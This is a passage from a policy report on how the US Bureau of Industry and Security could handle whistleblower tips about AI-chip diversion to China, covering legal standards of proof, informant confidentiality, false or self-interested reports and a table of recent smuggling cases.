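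The 80 percent is also only the probability that someone diverted the servers. If there is a 50 percent chance that the manufacturer knew about a diversion, given that one occurred, the probability that it knowingly supplied one is 40 percent. BIS might have enough evidence to act against the buyer but far too little to charge the manufacturer.

### What officials have to show at each step

The law expresses its standards in words rather than percentages, and officials have to show different things at different steps.

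| Official step | What officials must show | Can the accused answer first? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | No fixed standard; BIS decides | No |
| Temporary denial order | The order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an "imminent violation" | No, but they can appeal or oppose a renewal |
| Entity List addition | "Reasonable cause to believe", based on "specific and articulable facts", that a foreign party has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so | No, but they can ask BIS to remove them later |
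| Civil charge | "Reason to believe" that a violation has occurred | No, but they can contest the charge |
| Civil penalty | The violation is more likely than not | Yes, with a right to a hearing |
| Criminal conviction | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including that the accused acted wilfully | Yes, at trial |

A temporary denial order from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bars a company from dealing in goods that the EAR cover and forbids others to supply it with them. The first order lasts up to 180 days. Under the current regulation (eCFR, *Temporary denials*), a violation can be "imminent" because it is likely, even if BIS does not know when it will happen. To show that a violation is likely, BIS may point to past conduct that was deliberate, covert or likely to recur. In 2025 it used this power against Apelsin, a Florida freight forwarder, after BIS investigators had concluded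 that the owner falsified shipping documents and told people in Russia and Türkiye how to get round US controls (BIS 2025). If the technician learned that the same buyer had ordered another 40 servers, BIS could try to stop that sale before proving what happened to the first 40.

The Entity List standard is partly about future risk. *License requirements that apply to entities*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, allows the bureau to list a company for blocking an end-use check or misleading inspectors. A locked door in Johor proves little about where the servers went, but it could help justify a listing. BIS can even list a company because its government has persistently failed to cooperate with checks, which may not be the company's fault. The rule does not allow BIS to list American individuals or companies, so BIS could not use it against a manufacturer in California.

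The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs only "reason to believe" that a violation occurred to bring a civil charge, according to its *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*. A warning letter requires even less certainty. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* allows the agency to send one without a final finding, unless it has concluded that no violation occurred.

To impose a penalty in a contested case, BIS has to prove each charge separately by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the charge is more likely true than not. In a case decided by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), an administrative law judge found that 30 charges were proved and two were not.

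Courtroom rules of evidence do not apply at these hearings. The judge can admit relevant hearsay and decide how much weight to give it, so the technician's account of what the driver said could be admitted. The accused can still object to a written statement and ask to cross-examine the witness. If a company does not answer the charges within 30 days, the judge treats BIS's allegations as true. So BIS could win against a shell company in Kuala Lumpur that ignored the charges without producing a witness, although it might never collect the fine.

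BIS doesn't always have to prove what the accused knew. Breaking a denial order, for example, is a violation whether or not it was intentional. Other charges require "knowledge", which the EAR define to include an awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A sales manager who told staff not to ask where the servers were going might meet this definition even if nobody ever mentioned China.

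In a criminal case, prosecutors also have to prove that the accused acted wilfully, which courts generally take to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An honest misunderstanding of the licensing rules can therefore be a defence to a criminal charge, even if BIS could still impose a fine. The maximum criminal sentence is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

False paperwork can help prove wilfulness, because someone who believed a sale was lawful would have less reason to hide the destination. Prosecutors allege that Lui knew the chips were under US export controls and helped give manufacturers false documents, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. A tip that includes a message such as "don't mention China on the form" may be more useful to prosecutors than another photograph of the crates.

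### Anonymous tips, searches and stops

Two Supreme Court cases are the usual starting point for how much American police can rely on an anonymous tip.

In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), someone told police in an anonymous letter that a couple sold drugs, and that the wife would drive their car to Florida and the husband would fly down a few days later and drive it back loaded with them. Officers confirmed that he had flown to Florida, joined her at a hotel and set off north by car the next morning. A judge issued a search warrant, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

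The Supreme Court upheld the warrant. Earlier cases had required a tip to pass separate tests of the informant's basis of knowledge and truthfulness. The Court replaced them with a judgement of all the circumstances, in which strength on one point can make up for weakness on the other. Those circumstances must show a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime. The letter wrongly said the wife would fly home, but police had confirmed enough of its predictions to make the rest believable.

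The Court reached the opposite result in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched a young man matching the description and found a gun. The Court unanimously held the search unlawful. Anyone at the bus stop could have described his shirt, and the police had no independent reason to believe he was armed. A tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality", not just accurate in identifying a person.

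If an anonymous caller correctly describes a white van outside a warehouse near Los Angeles airport, that is little evidence that the servers inside are going to China, because any passer-by could see the van. If the caller also predicts that a named forwarder will rebook three crates from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen on Friday, and the forwarder does so, the caller probably knows something about the scheme. The prediction would still not show whether the sender had a licence, which BIS could check in its own records.

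These cases concern searches and stops, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts. They set no minimum standard for opening a lead, reading an export filing or questioning a foreign company, so BIS can look into an anonymous tip that would never justify a search warrant. An agent normally needs a warrant to search an office in California or read someone's emails, and would then have to consider *Gates*. Customs officers generally do not need a warrant to inspect goods leaving the country. The Fourth Amendment does not usually protect a foreign company's warehouse in Malaysia, where local law governs the search.

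### Letting the accused answer

The more BIS relies on a reporter's evidence, the harder it is to keep that evidence from the accused. The Federal Circuit's decision in *Royal Brush Manufacturing, Inc. v. United States* (2023) illustrates this conflict. The case is about pencils, but the alleged scheme resembles chip diversion.

In February 2018 the pencil company Dixon Ticonderoga complained to US customs, alleging that a competitor, Royal Brush, was importing Chinese pencils through the Philippines to avoid antidumping duties. A customs official visited the supposed manufacturer there and took photographs that the official believed showed workers repacking Chinese pencils in boxes labelled "Made in the Philippines". On a second visit, officials calculated that the factory could not make as many pencils as the United States was importing from it.

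Customs found that Royal Brush had evaded the duties, but it never showed the company the photographs or the capacity figures, which it considered confidential business information. When a lower court ordered it to provide summaries, customs replaced the photographs with captions such as "photo of a different sign" and the figures with the word "number". It also refused to let Royal Brush submit evidence in reply.

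The Federal Circuit ruled that this violated the company's right to due process. If the government uses evidence to prove its case, the accused must have a chance to show that it is wrong. The court rejected the argument that customs had no authority to share confidential material. Customs could have used a protective order, which lets the other side see evidence but not disclose it. Royal Brush also did not have to prove that seeing the evidence would have changed the result.

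More than five years after Dixon's complaint, the court sent the case back so that Royal Brush could see the evidence and respond. It did not decide whether the company was guilty. The ruling soon affected other cases. The government admitted in a case about wooden cabinets that it had mishandled confidential information in the same way, according to Trade Law Daily (2024).

The court's reasoning in *Royal Brush* would make it risky for BIS to base a penalty on an informant's statement that the accused could not see or challenge. But the ruling does not give an accused company an automatic right to learn who sent a tip. The secret evidence in that case was photographs and production figures, and Dixon's identity was already known. The court also noted narrow exceptions for classified information and state secrets.

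Under BIS's rules, the judge in a civil case can limit what BIS has to disclose, approve a summary that leaves out sensitive details, or let the company's lawyers see the evidence under a protective order. A summary works well for a trade secret but less well for a tip like "I saw this email in the Singapore office on 4 March", because the date and place could identify the reporter. Without those details, the company might be unable to check whether the email existed.

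In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the government can usually keep an informant's name secret, but not if the name would be relevant and helpful to the defence or essential to a fair trial. The informant in that case was the only other person involved in an alleged drug deal, so he might have been able to contradict the police. A sales coordinator who was the only other person on a call about sending chips to Shenzhen would be in a similar position. The government could more easily protect the name of someone who only told agents which invoice to look for. If the government refuses a court order to name an informant, the judge can dismiss the case.

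The conflict is less severe for the Entity List, because BIS can add a foreign company without first showing it the evidence. This protects the people who report diversion, but it also means that nobody outside the government tests their evidence before the listing takes effect.

### Finding evidence that can stand without the reporter

Investigators can best protect a reporter by using the report to find other evidence, which usually also strengthens the case. Agents can use the technician's purchase-order number to find the manufacturer's file, and use that file to find the freight forwarder's bookings. Employees of the manufacturer and the forwarder can confirm that the records are genuine, so BIS may be able to prove the diversion without the technician's statement.

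Yuri Montgomery had lost the right to take part in US exports after a criminal conviction, but in 2003 he helped a Macedonian company buy boots, shirts and other goods from American sellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proved its case against him largely with order emails, credit-card payments, shipping documents and his own admissions. The case did not depend on an informant, so Montgomery could not have defeated it by discrediting one. Neither side asked for a hearing, and the judge found all 13 remaining charges proved without one. Montgomery later admitted the violations in a settlement, according to BIS's *Final Decision and Order*.

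Agents also need to avoid exposing the reporter while they collect the records. If they ask the manufacturer for one purchase order the day after the technician asked about it, someone may guess who talked to them. They could instead request all of the manufacturer's large server orders for Malaysia that quarter, which is more work for both sides but makes it less obvious which order prompted the request.

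Some important facts leave no record. A manager may have told a salesperson in person to invent a user in Johor, and prosecutors might need evidence of that conversation to prove that the manager acted wilfully. They could look for another witness, or for a later message that makes sense only if the conversation took place. Agents in the United States could also record the salesperson's next call with the manager, if the salesperson consents. If none of this works, the salesperson may have to testify, and the manager's lawyer can then ask about the salesperson's motives and part in the scheme.

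Even after prosecutors find better evidence than the report, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires them to give the defence any important information in it that favours the accused. If the technician also told BIS that the manufacturer's salesperson had twice asked why the servers were missing, that could suggest the salesperson knew nothing about the diversion. The salesperson's lawyers would be entitled to that information even if prosecutors never planned to call the technician as a witness.

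## False, self-interested and tainted reports

An informant's motive for going to BIS matters less than it seems, although a defence lawyer who gets to question the informant will usually ask about it. People with selfish motives often send accurate reports. For example, a distributor that wants a rival's customer may hold a genuine invoice. Sincere informants can also be wrong, since a technician worried only about smuggling may have looked in the wrong server hall.

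A mistake, a true report sent for gain and a lie can look much the same when they arrive, but officials should respond to them differently. If the technician in Johor was wrong about the missing servers, BIS should close the lead and leave the technician alone, or the next person who sees an empty hall will keep quiet. If the distributor's invoice is genuine, BIS should use it and check what the distributor left out. If someone forged the invoice, BIS should drop the case against the company named on it and investigate the sender.

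Deliberately false tips seem to be rare in American reward programmes. An article in FREE Policy Briefs, a series by a network of economists, mentions only a few anecdotal cases of malicious or false reporting. This evidence is fairly weak, because an agency that drops a bad tip has little reason to find out whether the sender was lying or mistaken.

### A rival who wants to delay a shipment

A company can send a tip with little effort, and the tip could seriously harm the business it accuses. Suppose two distributors in Singapore are competing to supply 200 servers, and one tells BIS that the other plans to resell them to China. BIS may then take longer over the other distributor's licence application, or its questions may lead the manufacturer to suspend the order. If the buyer needs the servers this quarter, it will buy from the distributor that sent the tip, even if BIS later finds nothing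 wrong.

There is no known public case of a company doing this with AI chips. The closest documented case was brought under the customs procedure for complaints about evaded duties, and it shows how much an unproven accusation can harm the accused company. A coalition of American aluminium producers accused Kingtom, a Chinese-owned manufacturer in the Dominican Republic, of passing off Chinese aluminium as its own. The judge's opinion in *Aluminum Extrusions Fair Trade Committee v. United States* (Eaton, 2024) gives the dates.

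| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 October 2020 | The American producers file their allegation |
| 2 February 2021 | Customs opens an investigation |
| 10 May 2021 | Customs imposes interim measures, including a requirement to complete paperwork and pay duties before it releases goods |
| 30 August to 2 September 2021 | Officials visit the factory and confirm that it can make the amounts it exports |
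| 4 February 2022 | Customs nevertheless finds that Kingtom evaded duties |
| 29 June 2022 | A different customs office reverses that finding on appeal |
| 13 June 2024 | The court upholds the reversal |

Customs cleared Kingtom more than 13 months after the interim measures began. The court noted a "total lack" of evidence that Kingtom had imported Chinese-made extrusions into the Dominican Republic, according to Trade Law Daily's *Exporter's 'Intimidation Tactics' Against Employees Don't Warrant AFA in Evasion Case* (2024). Customs also reversed its findings against Kingtom in two related cases, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade.

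None of this shows that the American producers lied. Kingtom had deleted its accounting records from before 2020, which would make even an honest competitor suspicious. The producers stood to gain whether or not they believed the allegation, so their motive doesn't show whether they lied.

Customs can also clear a company too quickly. In a case about cabinets shipped through Malaysia, Customs first found evasion, partly because an undisclosed warehouse held Chinese and Malaysian cabinets in identical packaging. It then reversed itself, saying there was "no evidence" of the scheme. A judge ordered it to reconsider, according to Woodworking Network's *Judge rebukes antidumping reversal, orders Customs to revisit*.

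A company can also accuse a rival in public. The Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC sued its American competitor Micron, alleging that Micron had secretly funded a website that called YMTC's chips a security threat. YMTC said that in October 2022 Apple suspended plans to buy its chips, a few months after the website published a report urging Apple to do so. A legal blog post, *anti-Chinese memory chips blog & report weren't commercial speech* (2026), reports that a federal court rejected YMTC's false-advertising claim in August 2026. The court considered the publications political speech even if Micron stood to profit from them, and advertising law does not cover political speech. It did not decide whether Micron had paid for the publications.

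BIS can reduce what a company gains from a malicious tip by checking export filings and licence records before contacting the accused company's suppliers. It can also ask the company that sent the tip whether the two are bidding for the same order.

### An employee who sells silence

An employee who finds an email about sending servers to Shenzhen can report it or ask the employer for money to keep quiet, which may pay better. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) includes this choice in a mathematical model of whistleblowing. In the model, a guilty firm will pay up to the fine multiplied by its chance of losing the case. The employee will accept anything above the expected gain from reporting plus the cost of arranging the deal.

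If a firm faces a $10 million fine and has an 80 percent chance of losing, it would pay up to $8 million for an employee's silence. With an award of 30 percent of the fine, the employee could expect only $2.4 million from reporting, so any payment between those amounts makes both better off. In the model, if the deal costs nothing to arrange, only a reward larger than the fine can prevent it. The Senate's bill would cap awards at 30 percent of the fine.

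In practice, it is harder for an employee and a firm to agree on a payment for not reporting a diverted shipment, because blackmail is a crime, neither side can sue the other for breaking the deal, and a colleague may report the shipment anyway. An employee could also threaten an innocent firm with a false report, but the firm can refuse to pay if it knows that the report would probably fail and get the employee in trouble.

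Based on their model, Buccirossi and his co-authors oppose requiring employees to report internally first, because a guilty manager would then know whom to pay. The Senate's bill doesn't require most employees to do this. But compliance staff may have to wait 120 days after an internal report to qualify for an award, which would give a guilty manager four months to offer them money.

No public chip case involves proven blackmail. In the closest case, prosecutors say the Super Micro employee in Taiwan took a share of the profits after learning that servers were going to China. In finance, the best-documented problem is companies using contracts to keep people quiet. J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million after the SEC charged it with using settlement agreements to impede hundreds of clients from reporting possible violations, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for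 Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

### A smuggler who reports another smuggler

A smuggler may know which rivals move servers through Kuala Lumpur, what they charge and which forwarder they use. Reporting them removes competition and might earn the smuggler an award. The information may well be accurate, but BIS could spend years dismantling one network while the informant takes over that network's customers.

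A smuggler could report a rival for diverting AI chips, but no public case is known to have started that way. People involved in securities misconduct do report it and receive money. The SEC reduced four awards in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It had reduced three for the same reason the year before.

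There is a good argument for paying such people. Buccirossi and his colleagues describe earlier work by Spagnolo on rewarding the first member of an illegal group to report it. The reward can deter people from joining, because they know any partner could profit by turning them in. To keep this deterrent without protecting the informant's own business, BIS could check the informant's shipments as carefully as the rival's.

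### A short seller

A short seller can profit from a false allegation if the share price falls before investors learn that it is false. Hindenburg stood to profit from the export allegation in its report on Super Micro, but the report is not a documented case of a false allegation.

A financial interest does not disqualify an informant from an SEC award. Competitors and market observers can qualify, and about 38 percent of award recipients in fiscal 2024 were outsiders.

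The Senate's bill could create another, so far hypothetical, opportunity for short sellers. If one of BIS's 90-day updates confirmed to a short seller that it was investigating a manufacturer, the short seller could bet against the company's shares before the news was public. BIS should normally use its power to withhold that confirmation when an informant might trade on it.

### A reporter who waits for the fine to grow

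Because an award is a percentage of the fine, an informant may earn more by letting the smuggling continue. The largest possible award for 27 servers at the price in the Lui order is about $4.6 million. An employee who waited for two more shipments of the same size before reporting could receive up to $13.7 million. If each server held eight chips, the delay would let another 432 chips reach China.

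The bill lists timeliness among the factors that BIS must consider when it sets an award, but this may not be enough to discourage waiting. Suppose BIS pays 30 percent for a prompt report and 10 percent for a late one. An employee who reports after three shipments then gets as much as one who reports after the first, and an employee who waits for a fourth gets more.

BIS could not fix this by leaving out the later shipments when calculating an award, because any award must be at least 10 percent of the whole fine collected. It could refuse to pay, but then someone who had already waited would have no financial reason to come forward.

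Waiting has risks for the employee too. A colleague may report first, an agent may start asking questions, or the smuggler may spend the money before BIS can collect it. The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025, up from three the year before. Its annual reports don't show whether any of those whistleblowers were waiting for a larger fine.

### A flood of tips

A foreign government that wanted to protect smugglers could send BIS thousands of plausible tips and hope that agents overlooked the true ones. It could also use forged invoices to frame an honest data-centre operator in Malaysia, so that American suppliers stopped selling to the operator. There is no public evidence that any state or smuggling network has done either to BIS.

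A few people can easily send a large share of the tips an agency receives. In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people. The same two sent about 7,000 in 2023 and 14,000 in 2024, while everyone else together sent roughly 11,000 in each of those years, according to *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, an analysis by the law firm Carlton Fields. The SEC has not accused the two of lying, and a person can send thousands of tips in good faith.

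BIS probably receives about 480 tips a year, so 12,000 more would be 25 times its usual number. Reviewing them at four hours each would occupy about 25 people full time for a year. BIS could discard obvious duplicates much faster, but a state could use AI to write tips that did not resemble one another. The bill would give BIS 60 days to judge each report from an individual, however many arrived.

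BIS could guard against false reports by starting with the reports that contain a detail it can check quickly, such as a serial number or a booking reference. Reports with forged details would pass this initial sorting, but an agent would often catch the forgery by comparing the details with the manufacturer's sales list.

### Can staging a violation pay?

Critics of rewards worry that people will arrange violations in order to report them. Grunewald replies that this would rarely make sense, because the conspirators would have to pay the fine. If BIS fined them $10 million and paid one of them an award of $1 million to $3 million, they would lose $7 million to $9 million between them.

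This works only if the people who share the award also pay the fine. The table applies the same figures to other schemes.

| Who stages the violation | Share of the fine they pay | Award | Result before any other punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owners of a company and an accomplice | $10 million | $1 million to $3 million | They lose $7 million to $9 million |
| An employee, without the owners' knowledge | $0 | $1 million to $3 million | The employee gains the whole award |
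| An outsider who tricks a careless seller | $0 | $1 million to $3 million | The outsider gains the whole award |
| The owners of a shell company that never pays | $0 | $0 | They gain nothing from the reward |

Grunewald acknowledges the employee's case but considers it extremely unlikely and knows of no example from other successful programmes. IAPS repeats the general argument that rewards come only from the wrongdoer's money, without mentioning this exception, in which the company is legally the wrongdoer and the employee keeps the award.

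A sales manager at an American server builder could approve an order knowing that the end-user statement is false, then report the company after the servers go to Shenzhen. The perjury condition doesn't prevent this, because everything in the report can be true. Grunewald argues that such a scheme would at least help BIS find weaknesses in the company's compliance, but that benefit is small if the chips are already in China.

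The manager would still risk a lot for an uncertain payment. A wilful violation can lead to prison, and the emails that prove the company's guilt might also reveal who approved the order. BIS would have to identify the manager before paying and could refuse to pay. These risks probably explain the lack of known cases better than the arithmetic.

When the SEC calculates a whistleblower's award, it excludes any penalty against a company whose liability rests substantially on conduct that the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated. Under this rule, the sales manager would get nothing from the company's fine. The Senate's bill has no such rule, and Congress could close the gap by copying the SEC's.

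The owners' calculation also changes if they profit from the diversion. In the Taiwanese case, the alleged profit was about 53 percent of the servers' value, so diverting $10 million of servers would earn about $5.3 million. If BIS settled for a $5 million fine and an accomplice collected 30 percent of it, the group would finish $1.8 million ahead instead of $0.3 million. But a voluntary self-disclosure can halve the penalty, which would save the company more than the award would bring in. The award would therefore give the owners little extra reason to break the rules.

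### The bill's safeguards against false reports

The U.S. Senate's text has three main defences against false reports. It allows awards only for information submitted under penalty of perjury, lets BIS ban people who send multiple reports that are not credible, and withdraws job protection from anyone who knowingly reports something false. The table compares the text with the SEC's programme, including rules in the Dodd-Frank Act.

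| Issue | Senate's bill | SEC programme |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | Needed for an award | Needed for an award |
| Anonymous reports | Allowed with or without a lawyer | Allowed, but a lawyer must represent anyone who wants an award |
| Repeat filers | BIS can ban a person after multiple reports that it judges not credible | The SEC can ban a person after three or more frivolous claims for awards |
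| Knowing falsehood | The sender loses protection against retaliation | The sender loses any right to an award |
| Participants | No express exclusion or reduction | A smaller award, or none after a related criminal conviction |

The perjury condition affects only people who want an award. A company that reports a competitor cannot claim one, so it does not have to swear that its report is true. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, but prosecutors have to find the person who lied and prove that they knew the statement was false.

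The bill would give BIS a broader power to ban people than the SEC has. The SEC can bar people for frivolous award claims but not for bad tips, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025 and one the year before. Under the bill, BIS could ban someone who sends thousands of useless tips. The SEC's rule wouldn't cover that person unless they also made three frivolous award claims.

Anonymity weakens both safeguards. BIS cannot ban a person it cannot identify or easily prosecute an anonymous liar for perjury, and a banned person can write again without a name. The SEC's approach helps somewhat, because an anonymous claimant must give a lawyer a signed declaration at the start, and the lawyer must check the client's identity. BIS could require the same of anonymous informants who may want an award, while still accepting unsigned tips from everyone else.

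The loss of job protection is well targeted, since it applies only to people who know their information is false. A technician who misread an empty hall, even carelessly, would keep the protection. However, the bill's confidentiality rule has no exception for knowingly false reports. On a plain reading, BIS would have to keep a liar's name from the employer unless disclosure became necessary in a public case, so the employer might never learn whom it was allowed to dismiss.

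Participants in a violation can claim awards unless they fall under another exclusion. BIS might argue that a smuggler obtained the information by "means that violates" criminal law, which would rule out an award. That clause seems aimed at people who steal documents or break into computers, and a court might not apply it to someone who knew about their own crime. Even if it did apply, a smuggler could use the 120-day exception by telling a supervisor, who in a smuggling company might be running the scheme.

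### When a false report pays

Buccirossi and his co-authors treat the decision to report as a bet. In their model, courts sometimes penalise innocent firms and clear guilty ones, and an employee whose case fails can face a second trial for lying. For a false report, the employee's expected gain is:

(chance that the innocent firm is penalised × reward) − (chance that it is cleared × chance that the liar is convicted × punishment) − cost of retaliation

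The formula for a true report has the same form, but it uses the chance that a guilty firm is penalised and the much smaller chance that an honest reporter is wrongly convicted. A well-designed programme makes the result negative for a false report and positive for a true one.

The next table uses invented numbers. The reward is $2 million and retaliation costs the employee $50,000. BIS penalises 50 percent of the guilty firms that employees report and 3 percent of the innocent ones. A liar whose report fails has a 20 percent chance of a punishment as bad as losing $1 million.

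| Type of report | Expected reward | Expected punishment | Retaliation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and signed | $1,000,000 | About $0 | $50,000 | $950,000 |
| False and signed | $60,000 | $194,000 | $50,000 | −$184,000 |
| False and anonymous until BIS collects a fine | $60,000 | About $0 | About $0 | $60,000 |

The last row applies the model to the Senate's bill and is not a case in the paper. An anonymous liar can wait to see whether the lie works and give their name only if there is money to collect. The liar's expected gain and risk are both small.

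BIS could offer smaller rewards to discourage false reports, but honest insiders would then have less reason to report. Demanding more proof would protect innocent firms but let more guilty ones escape. In the model, nobody reports if the standard of proof is far too strict, and employees report guilty and innocent firms alike if it is far too lax. Firms then have less reason to obey the law, because they expect to be reported either way.

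In the model, only greater accuracy always helps. If BIS penalised 1 percent of the innocent firms instead of 3 percent, the anonymous liar's expected gain would fall to $20,000, and honest reporters would lose nothing. This is another reason to look for records that do not come from the reporter.

The paper also warns against reward programmes in countries where courts are unreliable or protection from retaliation is weak. BIS would rely on American courts, but a clerk in Kuala Lumpur would have little protection, and many of the records that could expose a lie would be abroad. The risk of error is therefore probably higher for reports about foreign resellers than for those about American manufacturers.

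### Why inspections should not follow tips too closely

Intimidation can also keep witnesses from sending BIS true reports. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a possible wrongdoer, a witness, and an authority that cannot verify the reports it receives. The wrongdoer does not see the witness's report but does see whether the authority intervenes, and can threaten to punish the witness if the authority acts.

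Suppose the owner of a data centre in Johor tells the only technician, "If inspectors come, you're fired." Losing the job would cost the technician $50,000. If BIS inspects 60 percent of the sites it receives tips about and no others, sending a tip raises the technician's chance of dismissal from zero to 60 percent, an expected cost of $30,000. The owner loses nothing by making the threat, because a technician who believes it will stay silent and the inspectors will never come.

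If BIS also inspects 40 percent of similar sites without a tip, sending one raises the technician's chance of dismissal only from 40 to 60 percent, so the expected cost of tipping falls to $10,000. The threat also becomes expensive for the owner, who after routine inspections must either dismiss technicians who sent no tip or stop carrying it out.

An authority that reacts too predictably to tips exposes its sources and eventually stops hearing from them. A fall in reports does not prove that smuggling has declined, because witnesses may be more afraid.

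In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) describe a field experiment on deniability at a garment company in Bangladesh. Researchers surveyed workers about harassment and automatically recorded a random share of the answers as complaints, so no manager could be sure that a recorded complaint came from the worker. Reports of physical harassment rose by 288 percent, of sexual harassment by 269 percent and of threatening behaviour by 46 percent. The experiment supports the idea that deniability helps frightened people speak, although answering a survey is much less dangerous than reporting a smuggler to a foreign government.

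BIS does not have enough officers to inspect 40 percent of all data centres. It could still visit several sites in Johor in the same week, even if only one of them was the subject of a tip. An honest operator would lose a few hours to a random inspection, which is reasonable if it protects witnesses. BIS could not justify random fines or Entity List additions this way, so the method suits only early and mild steps. It should also not delay action on a good tip if the servers are about to be moved.

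### Companies that are wrongly accused

An accused company can lose its suppliers long before anyone proves a violation. A rumour may be enough for a cautious manufacturer to stop selling to it, even without a denial order or an Entity List addition.

More than five years after the Commerce Department blacklisted the Chinese chip maker Fujian Jinhua as a national-security threat, a federal judge acquitted the company of taking trade secrets from Micron, according to the South China Morning Post. Prosecutors had failed to prove the accusation, but the acquittal does not show that it was false.

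A company has much less recourse in court against BIS than against customs. Kingtom was able to defend its clearance before the Court of International Trade and later won a separate case there in September 2025. The court threw out a customs finding that Kingtom had used forced labour, because customs had not adequately explained it, according to Crowell & Moring's *CIT Vacates CBP Forced Labor Finding Against Aluminum Importer* (2025). The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary law on court review of federal agencies, so a company on the Entity List can sue only on narrow grounds, such as a clear abuse of BIS's legal authority or a breach of the Constitution.

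A successful court case can be slow to take effect. Customs reversed its finding against another aluminium importer, Columbia Aluminum Products, but the interim measures stayed in place until the court entered its judgment, as Trade Law Daily's *CIT Says CBP Doesn't Need to Immediately Reverse Interim EAPA Measures* (2024) reports.

A company that wants to sue its accuser may never learn who that was. American law also generally protects people who report suspected crimes in good faith. A company that wins against the government is rarely compensated either. An acquitted defendant can recover legal costs only if the prosecution was vexatious, frivolous or in bad faith.

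BIS could prevent some of this harm by having any informal request to hold a shipment expire after a set period, such as 14 days, unless an agent finds independent support for the tip. It could also send a company a short letter when it closes an investigation that the company knows about. A distributor could show the letter to a manufacturer that had stopped selling to it. BIS should still be able to reopen the case if new evidence appears.

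### Suspicion based on ethnicity

Someone who knows that smuggled chips go to China may suspect colleagues because they are Chinese. Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born American hydrologist, worked for the National Weather Service, which is part of the Commerce Department. After a trip to China in 2012, she asked another federal official for information about American reservoirs, and the official reported her. Federal agents arrested her in 2014, but prosecutors dropped all charges the next year, before trial. In 2022 the Commerce Department agreed to pay her about $1.8 million.

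Chen's case shows how a colleague's report can turn an innocent connection to China into a criminal case, although it was not about export controls. A Senate committee report in 2021 found that the Commerce Department security unit that investigated her had focused on offices with high proportions of Asian American employees. The department closed the unit that year.

Ethnicity is also poor evidence of diversion. About three-quarters of Singapore's citizens and permanent residents are ethnic Chinese, so a tip that a Singaporean director "is Chinese" barely helps distinguish a smuggler from an honest distributor. A company's ownership is more relevant, because a sale may need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is in China. But Chinese ownership does not establish that goods went to China or came from there. Kingtom had Chinese owners and Chinese-made extrusion machines with Chinese-language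 controls, yet officials confirmed that the factory could make what it sold.

When BIS makes its planned changes to the tip form, it could add questions about what the accused person did and how the tipster knows. If a tip contains only a name, a nationality and a vague suspicion, an agent should look for a suspicious shipment or payment before questioning the person or contacting their employer. The agent who writes up the lead can leave out ethnicity but keep facts about ownership, travel or payments that bear on a particular shipment.

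## How often reports uncover violations

Officials have to weigh the harm that false reports do against the diversion that true ones uncover. The public cases give only a rough idea of how much diversion that is, because officials seldom explain how a case began.

The table lists twelve AI-chip cases from 2024 to 2026. Some are prosecutions, and others are investigations or seizures with no known charges.

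| Case | First alert | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies in Huawei processors, 2024 | Outside analysis | TSMC notified the Commerce Department after TechInsights' teardown |
| Megaspeed, US investigation opened in 2024 | Government monitoring | This is Commerce's account, which doesn't rule out an earlier tip |
| Server fraud in Singapore, February 2025 | Tip | The sender was anonymous |
| ALX Solutions, California, August 2025 | Unknown | The alleged exports lasted almost three years |
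| Four defendants, Florida, November 2025 | Unknown | About 400 A100 chips allegedly reached China |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas, December 2025 | Unknown | Agents received information about a warehouse when they were already investigating |
| Super Micro co-founder and two others, March 2026 | Unknown | BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment |
| Thai front company, March 2026 | Unknown | Prosecutors charged two Americans and a Chinese national |
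| 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport, June 2026 | Customs inspection | Customs did not say why officers chose the shipment |
| 130 servers in Taiwan, August 2026 | Unknown | Customs stopped 56 of them |
| Greg Lui, California, October 2026 | Unknown | The FBI thanked private companies for unspecified help |
| 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport, October 2026 | Customs inspection | Customs did not say why officers chose the shipment |

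The source of the first alert is unknown in seven of the twelve cases, including all six US prosecutions. Of the other five, one began with a tip, one with outside analysis, one with government monitoring and two with customs inspections. None is known to have begun with intelligence or with a company reporting its own unnoticed violation. If Malaysian customs officers used a tip to choose which crates to open, two or three cases would have begun with a tip instead of one.

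The Taiwanese case may also have begun with customs officers, who "detected irregularities" in the shipment of 56 servers, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China* (2026).

Some of the alerts of unknown origin may have come from companies. After Lui's arrest, Nvidia said its work with law enforcement "has led to prosecutions", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Nvidia did not say which prosecutions, or whether it had approached the authorities or only answered their questions.

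The announcements of the smaller US cases focus on what the defendants allegedly did. In the California case, the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* valued the exports at tens of millions of dollars. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025. The Justice Department (2025) described the Florida case as a deceptive effort to send chips through other countries. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) included the Thai case in a review of recent prosecutions.

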